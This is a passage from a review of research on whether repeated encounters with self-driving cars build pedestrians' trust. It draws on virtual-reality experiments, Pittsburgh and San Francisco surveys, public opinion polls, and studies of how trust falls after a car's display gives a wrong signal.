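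The researchers instead draw a conclusion about the lights. Ten of the 17 participants saw a display that showed when the car had detected them and when it would yield, while the other seven saw only that the car was driving itself. By the third session, everyone with the fuller display felt safe in every run once the yielding car was within 10 metres, whereas the others still had doubts at about 5 metres. But the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the overall score rose more in the group with the simpler display (from 0.79 to 0.87) than in the group with the fuller one (from 0.81 to 0.84).

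Yang (2024) reports similar evidence in *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds. The experiment linked a driving simulator to a room with a virtual street projected on its walls and floor. Thirty-two drivers each met one pedestrian 40 times, and the pedestrians knew that a real person was driving. Over four repetitions of each situation, pedestrians became more willing to cross, especially when the car was only 3 or 4 seconds away, even though the drivers braked no differently. The thesis's closing chapter calls these vehicles AVs, but the pedestrians were becoming bolder in front of human drivers.

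### Feeling safer without reporting more trust

Neither of these experiments measured self-reported trust in the car. *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) did, on three days within one week. In virtual reality, 24 people in Germany crossed a street four times a day. The traffic was either all AVs or a mix of AVs and human-driven cars, and the AVs appeared with or without a pulsing light to show that they would yield.

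Between the first day and the third, perceived safety rose from 1.77 to 2.38 on a scale from −3 to +3, and people's understanding of what the cars were doing rose from 3.74 to 4.11 out of 5. Mental effort fell from 6.17 to 4.54 out of 20, and the average crossing time fell from 20.2 seconds to 18.7.

Trust is not on this list. The paper's abstract and conclusion state that trust increased with repetition, but its results section reports no significant effect of repetition on trust and gives no trust scores by day. Only the light significantly affected trust, which averaged 4.27 out of 5 when the cars had it and 3.98 when they did not.

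Trust may not have shown a rise because its scale has only two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", so small changes are hard to detect with 24 people. This is more likely than trust having had little room to rise. Trust averaged 4.16 out of 5, about 79% of the way up the scale, but perceived safety started about 80% of the way up and still rose. Other researchers could settle the question by calculating daily averages from the anonymised data, which are available to them.

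The same team ran an online version in which 13 Germans and 15 Americans crossed with a mouse and keyboard, six times over three days. The light again raised trust, from 3.35 to 3.68, and the researchers again report no main effect of repetition on trust. The online participants' trust had plenty of room to rise, which is further evidence against the idea that an increase went undetected because scores were already near the top of the scale. Perceived safety did not rise online either. The German online sample trusted the cars less than the participants in virtual reality did (3.53 compared with 4.16) and found the task almost twice as demanding. Colley and colleagues conclude that results from the two methods can't be compared directly.

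With repeated encounters in virtual reality, people felt safer, understood more and needed less effort, but they did not report detectably more trust. One would expect this if they were mainly getting better at the task.

Unexpectedly, with repeated encounters, people spent less time waiting on the pavement when the cars had no light but more time when they had one. They may have learned to expect the signal and started waiting for it. On a real street, an observer might interpret the longer wait as growing distrust, but it could equally show growing reliance on the signal.

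Participants, however, gave conflicting accounts of how much the light influenced them. Their ratings of its influence on their decisions rose over the three days, but some wrote that they had stopped paying attention to it. One thought that such signals would soon be unnecessary because people "will trust the system". Either participants differed in how much they relied on the light, or they judged their own reliance poorly.

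Reported trust did rise in an earlier experiment. Yang reports that Faas, Kao and Baumann (2020) showed people videos of approaching self-driving cars in three sessions, seven to nine days apart. The cars had no display, a light showing that they were driving themselves, or lights showing both this and their intention to yield. As people gained experience, they reported more trust and decided to cross sooner, and the fuller display had more influence than the simpler one. The sessions were much further apart than in the other studies, so the result is better evidence that some effect lasts from one week to the next, although people watching a video are in no danger.

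### Learning from cars that do not simply give way

In a separate one-session experiment, trust rose even though every car signalled that it would not yield. Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio (2022), in *Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Time Pressure, and Repeated Exposure on Crossing Decisions*, put 18 people on a virtual street with an endless stream of AVs driving at 50 km/h and at most 40 metres (2.9 seconds) apart. The researchers told participants that the cars had emergency brakes but would stop at random. In fact, a car braked whenever somebody stepped out in front of it, and this happened in all 54 runs.

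Each person did this three times. Average trust rose from 3.28 out of 5 after the first run to 3.67 after the third, and time on the pavement fell from 25 seconds to 18. People's understanding of the cars did not change. They had apparently learned that the cars would brake, but not how or why, so their trust rested only on what Lee and See call performance.

The shorter waits can be explained without any increase in trust. No car would yield to a pedestrian who stayed on the pavement, so pedestrians had to step out to finish the task, and by the third run they all knew this. Even a pedestrian who distrusted the cars as much as before would have had reason to step out sooner.

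The rise in trust is also small compared with the effect of what the cars did. The same 18 people had already completed six crossings in other situations. In the first four, their trust averaged 3.89 when the AVs had a display and 3.08 when they did not, a difference twice as large as the gain from repetition. After three runs with the cars that did not yield, trust was still below 3.89. It seems to have dropped when the cars yielded less and then partly recovered. If it had simply accumulated with each encounter, it would have been highest at the ninth crossing.

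*How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (Zou, Ogle and colleagues, 2024) also used cars that did not always yield, in a virtual reality experiment with 50 people in the United States. Participants crossed a wide road 27 times, away from any marked crossing, to collect food from a restaurant. Cars with a blue signal drove in tight groups and never yielded. Cars with a yellow signal negotiated, meaning they yielded if the pedestrian walked into their path but kept going if she hesitated. Other cars did the same without a signal.

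On scales from 1 to 5, participants' attitude to AVs rose from 2.92 before the experiment to 3.80 after it, and their trust that AVs can detect and deal with pedestrians rose from 3.09 to 3.64. The researchers measured these only at the beginning and end, so the effect of any single crossing, such as the 27th, is unknown. Participants also learned what the colours meant in a training session between the two questionnaires, so some of the rise may come from that explanation rather than the crossings.

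The reported p-values are too small for a study of 50 people. The Wilcoxon test adds up ranks, and with 50 pairs of scores the total can't be more than 50 × 51 ÷ 2, or 1,275. The paper reports 2,288.5 for trust in the cars' effectiveness. The researchers probably treated each person's four answers as if they came from four different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is but doesn't change the averages.

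Zou and colleagues also found that considerate pedestrians gained more trust than others, the opposite of what the Guangzhou researchers had proposed. One possible reason is that the coloured signals rewarded people who followed them. But the researchers tested many possible influences, and the evidence for an effect of considerateness is moderate (p = .013 for attitude and .035 for trust in effectiveness).

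These results are compatible with the flat scores recorded when Joisten's car did not yield, because pedestrians in the studies could find out different things. Joisten's participants stood still and pressed a button, so when the car drove past they learned only that it had not stopped. On the two virtual streets, people could step out and discover that a car that had shown no sign of stopping would brake anyway. That lesson is more dangerous to take to a real road than learning that a car will stop for them if they wait, though 11 of the 18 people who faced the endless stream said they would wait in real life.

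### How quickly people learn

In most studies that follow people from one trial to the next, they learn fast and then level off. Yang relates this to the "power law of practice", a pattern psychologists have found in many skills, in which performance improves sharply at first and then more slowly. In one common form, the time a task takes on the *n*th attempt is the time the first attempt took, multiplied by *n* to a negative power. With a power of −0.3, for example, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19%, whether from the first attempt to the second or from the tenth to the twentieth.

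Yang's own experiments broadly fit this pattern. At a virtual crossroads, pedestrians turned their heads less often before crossing as they met more AVs. When the cars had a light showing that they were yielding, this change was already clear after the first exposure. Some of the cars without a light crept forward before they stopped, and people took longer to make sense of those. In another experiment, augmented reality displays added graphics to pedestrians' view of the street to show what the car was about to do. Pedestrians looked at the display and the car for less time with each repetition, and the largest drop came after the first.

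Other studies that Yang reviews give a similar picture:

- De Clercq and others (2019) repeated each of several displays nine times in virtual reality. People felt safer over the first few repetitions and then levelled off, except with the word "WALK", which seems to have needed no learning.
- Lee and others (2022) found that pedestrians understood flashing headlights within the first block of trials but needed about 12 trials with a slowly pulsing band of light.
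- Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) showed people 100 video trials on a desktop screen, with displays that varied in colour, wording and symbols. The time people spent looking at the displays fell with practice, whatever the design.

In these studies people were largely learning what a signal means, not whether to believe it. A pedestrian may need a dozen encounters to work out that a pulsing light means "I am yielding", and until then the light can't do much for her trust. Once she knows, each further encounter can show her whether the car does yield when it signals. A rise in confidence over the early trials with a new display may therefore level off because people have learned what its signals mean.

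A smooth average curve can also hide how individuals learn. Yang notes that psychologists who study practice debate this. Suppose that ten people each jump from 3 to 5 on a trust scale in a single step, five after the first encounter, two after the second, and one each after the third, fifth and tenth. Their average starts at 3.0, rises to 4.0, 4.4 and 4.6 over the first three encounters, and reaches 4.8 after the fifth and 5.0 after the tenth. This looks like the steady learning with flattening gains that the updating model predicts, although nobody learned gradually. Researchers have to plot each person separately to tell gradual learning from sudden jumps.

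Researchers also can't infer the cause of the curve from its shape, because updated beliefs about the car, practice at crossing and growing familiarity with a signal should all produce large early gains and small later ones.

### Trust, habituation or practice

A virtual reality experiment published in 2026 shows how hard it is to choose between these causes. Thirty people crossed in front of automated cars and lorries, uphill and downhill, in sun and mist, in each of two sessions. In the second session, they began to cross 31% earlier, spent 59% less time looking at the vehicle and had 56% fewer skin-conductance responses.

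These three changes are large, and all are consistent with people having come to trust the vehicles. But none of the three measures is a rating of trust, and each could have changed for other reasons.

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains without judging how well they brake. The drop in skin conductance looks much like habituation. The headset, the virtual street and the approaching lorry were all new in the first session, and by the second they had caused no harm.

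Practice could explain the earlier start, just as it may explain why the pedestrians in Leeds became more willing to cross in front of human drivers.

The drop in gaze in the second session is the change that looks most like trust, but it is weak evidence of trust unless something else supports it. In the same experiment, participants who crossed under time pressure looked at the lorry 91% less than those who were not in a hurry. That is a larger drop than the second session produced, and being in a hurry gives people no reason to trust the vehicle more.

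Habituation can't explain everything, though. Joisten's participants felt no safer in front of a car that did not yield, however often they saw it, so repetition did not simply dull their judgement. Their bodies may still have reacted less each time, because a person can be calm around a car and still judge it unsafe to step in front of it. An experiment that measures only calmness or only judgement may miss that the two can change separately.

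The three explanations differ most in what they predict when circumstances change. If an ordinary car replaces the AV after the tenth encounter and people still cross early and calmly, practice is the likelier cause. If their arousal returns after a month away, or when the car is a different colour, it had probably only habituated. Learned trust in AVs should last through the month away, carry over to another street where AVs run, and disappear when the pedestrian finds out that a person is driving. Researchers could test these predictions by collecting a trust rating after every encounter and giving each participant a separate random order.

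## What people say in cities where self-driving cars operate

In the experiments, researchers decided how many self-driving cars people would meet and usually how the cars would behave. In cities where the cars operate, how often residents meet them depends on chance and the residents' own habits. If encounters build trust, residents who have met more of the cars should trust them more. Surveys in Pittsburgh found roughly that, but people who like the technology may be more likely to notice the cars, seek them out and answer surveys about them.

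### The name on the car door

Uber began testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016. In *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* (2018), Reig, Norman and colleagues at the city's Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's cars. The researchers knew of no earlier interviews with pedestrians about self-driving cars in ordinary traffic.

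Pedestrians tended to trust the cars more if they viewed technology favourably, had a good opinion of Uber, or knew what self-driving technology is and how it might fit into everyday life. All of these can be true of someone before they meet a self-driving car. Since everyone in the study had already met one, the interviews can't show how much trust the encounters added.

The influence of the brand fits what Lee and See call purpose, the part of trust that depends on who built a machine and why. Pedestrians can't inspect the software, but they can see the company's name on the car. People can also judge the company and the technology differently. BikePGH, a Pittsburgh group that campaigns for people who walk and cycle, ran a survey after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), many respondents wrote that they distrusted Uber but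 had not turned against AVs in general.

People who come to trust one company's cars may therefore not extend that trust to another's. The interviews also don't establish the direction of the influence, because a pedestrian who meets an Uber car that drives courteously may come to think better of Uber. An experiment could separate the two effects by putting different company names on the same car. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai supplied the only test car, so the researchers couldn't compare brands.

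### Pittsburgh in 2017 and 2019

BikePGH ran its first survey in early 2017. According to its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), the group first emailed its 2,900 donor-members, of whom 321 replied. It then opened the survey to the public through its website, social media and a few news articles, and received 798 more responses. The 2019 survey had 795 respondents, nearly half of them members. Respondents to both surveys chose to answer a cycling group's questions about self-driving cars, so they probably had stronger opinions than their neighbours.

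| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,119 | 795 |
| Had met an AV while walking | 46% | 61% |
| Had met an AV while cycling | 35% | 53% |

In 2017, BikePGH compared people who had cycled alongside a self-driving car with people who had not. Among the public respondents, 16% of those who had done so disapproved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground, compared with 20% of those who had not. BikePGH concluded that people accept self-driving cars more as they gain experience with them.

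A four-point difference is weak evidence for that conclusion. If 35% of the public respondents had cycled alongside an AV, as in the whole sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points either way, so there may be no real difference. Among BikePGH's own members, about 10% disapproved whether or not they had cycled alongside an AV. The comparison also concerns cycling rather than walking, and people can approve of a test site without trusting the cars. Some respondents, for example, welcomed the new industry and its jobs.

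Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, found firmer evidence of an association in BikePGH's survey data. Among both pedestrians and cyclists, respondents who had interacted with AVs expected significantly greater safety benefits from them. The researchers recommended that lawmakers allow more testing on public roads, because the experience "will positively affect people's perceptions". The survey asked each person only once, so it can't support that prediction.

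Many more people had met an AV by 2019, yet approval of the testing had not changed significantly. About 70% approved and 19% disapproved. This may look like evidence against an effect of encounters, but it is hardly evidence either way. Suppose that cycling alongside an AV really did cause the whole four-point difference in disapproval. The share of people with that experience rose by 18 points, so disapproval should have fallen by

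0.04 × 18 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

795 respondents are too few to detect a fall this small. The death in Arizona, which 37% said had worsened their opinion, could also easily have offset it.

The written comments changed more than the approval figures. In 2017, several pedestrians reported that a self-driving car had not stopped while they waited at a crosswalk, which seemed to happen most at crossings without signals. One respondent asked how to tell whether "AI sees me". Others, used to aggressive drivers, found the cars so cautious that they couldn't predict them. By 2019, most people described their encounters in words like "unremarkable".

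People may have got used to the cars, or the cars may have improved. The cars were also different, since Uber suspended its road tests after the death and most later encounters were with vehicles from another company, Argo AI. According to *Autonomous vehicle safety*, a study of the 2019 survey, five companies ran only about 50 AVs in Pittsburgh. These cars carried safety drivers, and BikePGH pointed out that nobody outside could tell whether a car was driving itself, so some people who reported meeting an AV had probably met one that a human was driving.

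### A 2025 study of 2019 answers

Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, appears to bring the story up to date. The paper describes a survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists that Pittsburgh's transport department ran from March to June 2021. Its tables, however, add up to 787 people, and those people look very familiar:

| | BikePGH, 2019 | Bedekar's tables |
|---|---|---|
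| People | 795 | 787 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 26% | 26% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 22% | 22% |
| Extremely familiar with AV technology | 21% | 21% |
| Mostly familiar | 32% | 32% |
| Not familiar at all | 9% | 9% |
| Have a car in the household | 94% | 94% |

The two match too closely for the later one to be a separate survey done two years afterward. Bedekar cites a public dataset, BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, which is described as the cycling group's own project. The 2025 paper is therefore a new analysis of old answers, and Pittsburgh has two rounds of data, both collected when the cars had safety drivers.

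In Bedekar's re-analysis, respondents who were more familiar with AVs rated them as safer. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.84 among those not at all familiar with the technology, 3.52 among the somewhat familiar, 3.87 among the mostly familiar and 4.02 among the extremely familiar. These averages combine Bedekar's figures for people with and without cars. People with "shared cycling experience", which probably means having cycled near an AV, also gave higher ratings in every age group.

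The gap of nearly 1.2 points between the least and most familiar is large for a five-point scale. But the question was about the technology behind the cars, which people can learn about from an article without ever crossing in front of a car. Enthusiasts read more of these articles. Reig and colleagues had already linked trust to both knowledge and a liking for technology in their interviews, and the survey can't separate the two.

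### Regular encounters, divided opinions

Many residents of US cities now meet cars with nobody inside. In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who lived where driverless cars operated and met them regularly. Of those who gave details, 26 met the cars on foot at least once a week, including 12 who met them every day, which is far more experience than anyone gets in a laboratory.

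Nineteen participants said they trusted the cars to detect them and respond safely, and 19 expressed distrust. Twenty-five said they felt unsafe, or less safe than around human drivers, and 20 said they felt safe or safer. These counts include only people who raised the subject, and one person could be counted in both groups, so they aren't estimates of how many residents trust the cars. They do show that many people can remain wary even when they meet driverless cars every week.

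Some people had clearly changed their minds. One found the cars "a little unsettling" at first but was getting used to them. Another no longer worried about crossing because the cars had stopped "time and time again". A third had ridden in the cars many times and so was sure they would stop, which suggests that riding in them can also make people trust them as pedestrians. Researchers who counted only encounters on foot would attribute that person's confidence to the wrong experience.

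Seventeen participants mentioned letting AVs go first. One of them didn't trust the cars to see pedestrians and preferred to wait for them to pass. Surveys that record only whether someone has met an AV don't distinguish this from stepping out and watching the car brake.

The sample leans slightly toward people already interested in self-driving cars, because seven participants came from a Reddit forum on the subject and two more came through them. A recruitment agency found the other 43. All received between $25 and $80, which probably brought in some people with no strong feelings about AVs.

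### Comments from Wuhan

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who moves with the robotaxi?*, collected more than 170,000 public comments about Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service in Wuhan, central China. They labelled some by hand as coming from a passenger, a pedestrian or a motorist, then trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest. They used a second model to group comments with similar meanings, so they could separate judgements of the service, statements about trust and statements about what people would do.

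Comments from a pedestrian's perspective were mainly about safety, accountability, and whether people can tell what the car will do. They expressed more resistance than interest in trying the service. Passengers described good rides and expressed trust, but access rules, service boundaries and getting to and from the pick-up point discouraged them from using the service routinely. Motorists were defensive and complained about unpredictable driving, congestion and lost jobs.

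People who post comments aren't a representative sample of residents, so this doesn't show that Wuhan's pedestrians distrust robotaxis. Suppose that 10,000 pedestrians each meet a robotaxi and 100 of them have a bad experience. If one in five of those 100 posts a complaint and one in 1,000 of the others posts something favourable, there will be 20 complaints and about 10 favourable comments. About two-thirds of the comments would then be hostile, although 99% of the encounters went well.

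The size of the collection doesn't correct for who chooses to comment, and collecting more comments in the same way wouldn't either. A random sample of 170,000 people would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, but these commenters selected themselves. Some people post many times, and someone can comment on Apollo Go without living in Wuhan or having seen one of its cars.

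Comparing pedestrians with passengers is also difficult because passengers have chosen to ride. Anyone can comment as a pedestrian, but the most suspicious residents rarely comment as passengers. Hao and colleagues assigned the roles to comments instead of people, because the same person may complain about a car at a crossing and later praise a ride. Someone complaining about a crossing also has little reason to mention booking a trip, so the shortage of interest in trying the service may partly reflect the subject of the comment.

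The comments can show what kinds of complaints pedestrians make. They are concerned about being able to tell what the car will do, a problem researchers have tried to address with early braking and external displays.

### Most polls ask about riding

Polls use better samples than comment threads, but pollsters mostly ask people to imagine themselves as passengers or voters. BikePGH noticed this in 2017, when the motoring organisation AAA published a national survey that assumed people would give up driving their own cars, whereas BikePGH had asked how people felt about walking and cycling near AVs. Someone who refuses to ride in a robotaxi can still be comfortable crossing the street in front of one.

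The differences in subject matter are plain when the polls stand side by side:

| Poll | When | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrowSF, San Francisco | July 2025 | 802 voters | Allowing driverless cars on city roads, with passengers | 67% support, 29% oppose |
| San Francisco Chronicle | 2026 | 1,077 registered voters | Opinion of self-driving cars | 42% "a good thing", 18% negative, 39% mixed |
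| USC, Los Angeles County | 20 February to 10 May 2026 | 1,280 residents | Safety from crashes, as a way to travel | 9% rate AVs as safe |
| Marist, United States | 17 to 21 July 2025 | 1,542 adults | Trying a self-driving taxi | 45% likely or very likely |
| YouGov, Britain | November 2026 | British respondents in an eight-country study | Comfort with driverless cars | 73% uneasy |

GrowSF, which published *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), favours the cars, although a polling firm did the interviews. The survey asks in a single question whether driverless vehicles should "operate on San Francisco roads" and whether they should carry passengers. A pedestrian who is happy with the cars at her crossing but worried about taxi drivers' jobs would have to choose which part to answer.

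Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports the Chronicle's figures, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports those for Los Angeles County, where AVs had the lowest crash-safety rating of any mode of transport in the survey. The University of Southern California's researchers could not tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or expected human drivers to react badly to it. A pedestrian might reasonably worry about how human drivers will react without distrusting the robotaxi.

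In *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025), Marist Poll asked "how likely would you be to try a self-driving taxi service", with Waymo as the example. Naming the company could affect the answers if brand affects trust, as Reig and colleagues found. More recent national news is slightly more favorable. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported growing openness in October. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported in June that Texas residents supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

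YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found the British the most wary. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that the discomfort is about riding in one, and that people's greatest fear is job losses. Seeing the cars stop politely at zebra crossings would not ease that fear. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable too, though they tended to believe that the cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

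### Places and years with more cars

GrowSF asked people in San Francisco the same question about self-driving cars in September 2023 and July 2025. Support rose from 44% to 67%, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. The 23-point rise in support is far too large to be sampling error. GrowSF attributes it partly to increased familiarity. Among supporters, 30% said their reason was that the cars drive more safely than humans.

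Familiarity may well have contributed, but the poll didn't compare people who met the cars often with people who seldom did. The starting point was also unusually low. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) acknowledges that high-profile incidents, particularly with the robotaxi company Cruise, had made people in the city more sceptical. Some of the later rise may be a recovery from those incidents, and some may come from people who rode in a Waymo and liked it.

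Trust seems low in Los Angeles County, even though Los Angeles has Waymo's second-largest fleet by Bloomberg's estimates. Only 9% of the county's residents rate AVs as safe from crashes. This figure can't be compared with the share of people who call the cars a good thing, because it is much easier to call them that than to call them safe from crashes. The county is also far larger than Waymo's service area, so many respondents may hardly ever see one of its cars. Only 5% had used a driverless ride service in the previous year.

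In London, by contrast, few people have met a self-driving car, and most are uneasy about them. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, counted a couple of dozen test vehicles there in October, each with a safety driver in control. The unease is consistent with the idea that encounters build trust, but it is equally consistent with Londoners simply disliking driverless cars, and British unease about jobs gives some reason to think they do.

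Marist's figures allow a cruder comparison. In big cities, where most robotaxis run, 31% of people said they were very likely to try one, against 14% in suburbs, 13% in small cities, 9% in rural areas and 3% in small towns. But 58% of men and only 31% of women said they would take one. Men and women live in the same cities and have similar access to the cars, so two groups can differ widely for reasons other than exposure.

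Politics has a similar effect in San Francisco. In the Chronicle's poll, 54% of moderates called the cars a good thing, but only 25% of progressives did. Both groups share their streets with the largest Waymo fleet in the country. Differences in how often they meet robotaxis are unlikely to explain the 29-point gap, even if progressives walk in different neighbourhoods.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries in which 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses, so the number of driverless cars in a country can explain at most that much. Exposure could still matter more within a country, where some people live in central San Francisco and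 others have never seen a robotaxi.

### A gap without any change of mind

After Pittsburgh's 2019 survey, BikePGH's advocacy director told Brambila that people with more exposure to self-driving cars were more comfortable with them (*Pittsburgh residents don’t fear driverless vehicles, survey says*, 2019). That describes the answers fairly, but it doesn't follow that exposure made people comfortable, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

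In a hypothetical group of 1,000 fans of technology and 1,000 sceptics, 8% of the fans and 27% of the sceptics disapprove of AV testing. Fans are more likely to report meeting an AV (70%, compared with 50% of sceptics), perhaps because they recognise the cars. The example assumes that meeting an AV changes nobody's opinion.

| | Met an AV | Disapprove | Never met one | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
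| Fans | 700 | 56 | 300 | 24 |
| Sceptics | 500 | 135 | 500 | 135 |
| Total | 1,200 | 191 (16%) | 800 | 159 (20%) |

Disapproval is 16% among people who have met a self-driving car and 20% among people who haven't, exactly as in Pittsburgh in 2017. The people who reported encounters were already more favourable, and the encounters didn't change their views.

Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews suggest how such a difference could arise. Some participants waved at the cars, filmed them or looked inside to see whether anybody was driving. Fourteen described resistance, including protests, attacks and changing direction to avoid a self-driving car. People's attitudes can therefore affect how much contact they have with the cars. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people of the same age, politics and interest in technology, but they can only match people on things they have thought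 to ask about.

News is another difficulty, because it reaches people whether or not they ever meet an AV. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), robotaxi users attributed some of their basic trust to the absence of bad news, particularly about accidents, and some to government oversight. In Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews, 28 of the 52 participants mentioned reports or stories of fatal accidents, most of which involved Tesla's partially automated system, which needs a human driver to supervise it. A pedestrian may therefore trust a Waymo less because of a Tesla crash.

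News coverage can make encounters with self-driving cars appear to affect trust more or less than they do. If coverage turns favourable while a fleet is growing, trust will rise along with the number of encounters, even if the encounters contribute nothing. But if good news reassures people who have never encountered the cars, their trust will move closer to that of people who have, and a survey comparing the two groups will understate the effect of encounters.

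In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about fully operational autonomous taxis, more than 76% of respondents agreed that seeing widespread use increased their trust. This doesn't settle what changed their minds, because the statement supplied the explanation and respondents could only agree or disagree. The statement also describes trust that comes from other people's choices. Someone may be reassured by seeing a family ride in a robotaxi without learning whether it would stop for her.

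### Asking the same residents twice

A better survey would cover the same residents before a robotaxi service opens and again a year or so later. Researchers could then compare each person's answers from before and after, as in the experiments.

Among the city surveys, GrowSF's two polls come closest to a before-and-after survey of the same residents, but GrowSF questioned different voters each time, and driverless cars were already on the streets in 2023. The polls show only the net change, a 23-point rise in support. Support could have risen that much because 23% of voters were won over and none were lost, or because 35% were won over and 12% were lost. In the second case, many people's trust would have fallen, perhaps after a bad encounter, but they can't be identified from two separate samples. Researchers could identify them by surveying the same residents twice, and could then ask them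 what had happened.

A survey would need questions about crossing the road near self-driving cars as well as riding in them. People would also need to report separately on their rides, their encounters on foot and the news they had seen, since any of these might have changed their answers. Memory is a poor measure of encounters because enthusiasts notice more of the cars. Researchers could instead estimate exposure from the number of robotaxis on the streets where each person usually walks, if the company shared the data.

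Researchers would also need a comparison group, such as residents just outside the service area, who would see much of the same news but few of the cars. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, because companies choose where to operate and may start in neighbourhoods where residents are already friendly to self-driving cars.

Such a survey would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a quarter of residents change from supporting to not supporting the cars or the other way round, in roughly equal numbers. With 1,000 people inside the service area and 1,000 outside it, the standard error of the difference is

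√(0.25 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 6 percentage points, which is 2.8 times its standard error, the same multiplier used for the experiments. It would probably miss an effect as small as the four-point gap in Pittsburgh.

Researchers could start in London, where they can still question residents before most of them have met a driverless car. The USC figures for Los Angeles come from LABarometer, a survey that tracks attitudes to transport across the county. If some of the same people answer it again as Waymo expands, researchers could compare those whose streets have gained robotaxis with those whose streets have not.

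## When trust falls, and when it goes too far

Nearly every encounter described so far ended well. Researchers can't have a robotaxi drive at someone on a public road to test how it affects trust, so most of the evidence on bad encounters comes from virtual reality, simulators and videos. In these experiments, the failure is usually in the car's external display, which shows a light or symbol to signal that the car will yield, but the car drives on.

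### One failure after a run of good encounters

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, put 18 people on a virtual pavement where a waste container blocked the way, so they had to step into the road as a car approached at 30 km/h. A green figure on the car's grille meant the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. Everyone met the car 12 times. For nine of them, the display was wrong once, in the ninth encounter. After each encounter, participants rated from 1 to 5 how safe they had felt, how much they trusted the display and how confident they were in the car.

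All three ratings started high, dropped sharply in the ninth encounter and recovered in the tenth. The only evidence for this pattern is a graph describing nine people. The paper's statistical test doesn't support it. The test compares the two groups' ratings across all 12 encounters, and the group that saw the failure gave the higher ratings. Its confidence in the car averaged 4.01, against 3.56 in the group that saw no failure. The test also treats each person's 12 ratings as if they came from 12 people.

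*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment at the University of Leeds, in a room with a virtual street projected around the participant. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each met a car 50 times, and it always came round a blind bend at 30 mph (48 km/h). In 18 of the first 36 trials, a white band of light pulsed on the car, and each time the car stopped. In the 37th trial, the light came on but the car kept going at full speed. The same thing happened in the 50th, after 12 more normal trials, six of them with the light. In normal trials with the light, half of the participants saw it one second before the car began to brake, and the others saw it one second after.

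A master's thesis on the same experiment, Kaleefathullah (2020), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, gives the average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the ratings for trials in which the light came on:

| | Light before braking | Light after braking |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Third block | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| First failure | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Fourth block | 6.9 | 6.9 |
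| Second failure | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Trust grew by half a point or less between the first and third blocks, then fell quickly after a single failure. It regained 80 to 90% of what it had lost, but in the fourth block it was still lower than in the first. The lasting loss is clear for people used to the early light (p < .001) and less certain for the others (p = .057).

The ratings of about 2 overstate the damage, because people gave them moments after a car had driven at them. They were rating their trust in "the behavior and appearance of the automated vehicle" that had just failed. The fourth block is a better guide to learned trust, and by then one group had lost 1.2 points and the other 0.5.

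Participants also seem to have lost trust in the light more than in the car. In trials where the car stopped without showing a light, trust did not fall after the failure, going from 5.5 to 5.7 in one group and from 6.3 to 6.4 in the other. Lee and See recommend trust that is specific in this way. Holländer and colleagues, however, had found that confidence in the car dropped along with trust in the display, and suggested that a faulty display makes people doubt the whole car. The two results are compatible if doubt about the car passes more quickly than doubt about the display.

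One mistake in 50 encounters may be easier to forgive than several. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, showed 36 people videos of a car approaching in a car park and asked them to imagine crossing an empty parking space in front of it. On the twelve-statement scale, which runs from 1 to 7, trust was 4.75 at the start and 5.32 after 18 encounters in which the car's light matched its movements. The light was wrong in six of the next 18 encounters, and trust fell to 4.04, well below its starting level.

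The experiment ended there, so it can't show how far trust would have recovered. Surprisingly, a display that was wrong a third of the time still scored at the middle of the scale. Half of the errors were harmless, though. In those, the light signalled that the person could cross, and the car drove straight past the space. In the other half, the car turned into the space without signalling anything.

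The 17 participants aged 65 or over trusted the display more than the younger participants throughout (5.17 against 4.29 on average). Their opinion of its usefulness also fell less after the errors. Older people are more likely to be badly hurt in a collision, so being slow to doubt a faulty display is more dangerous for them.

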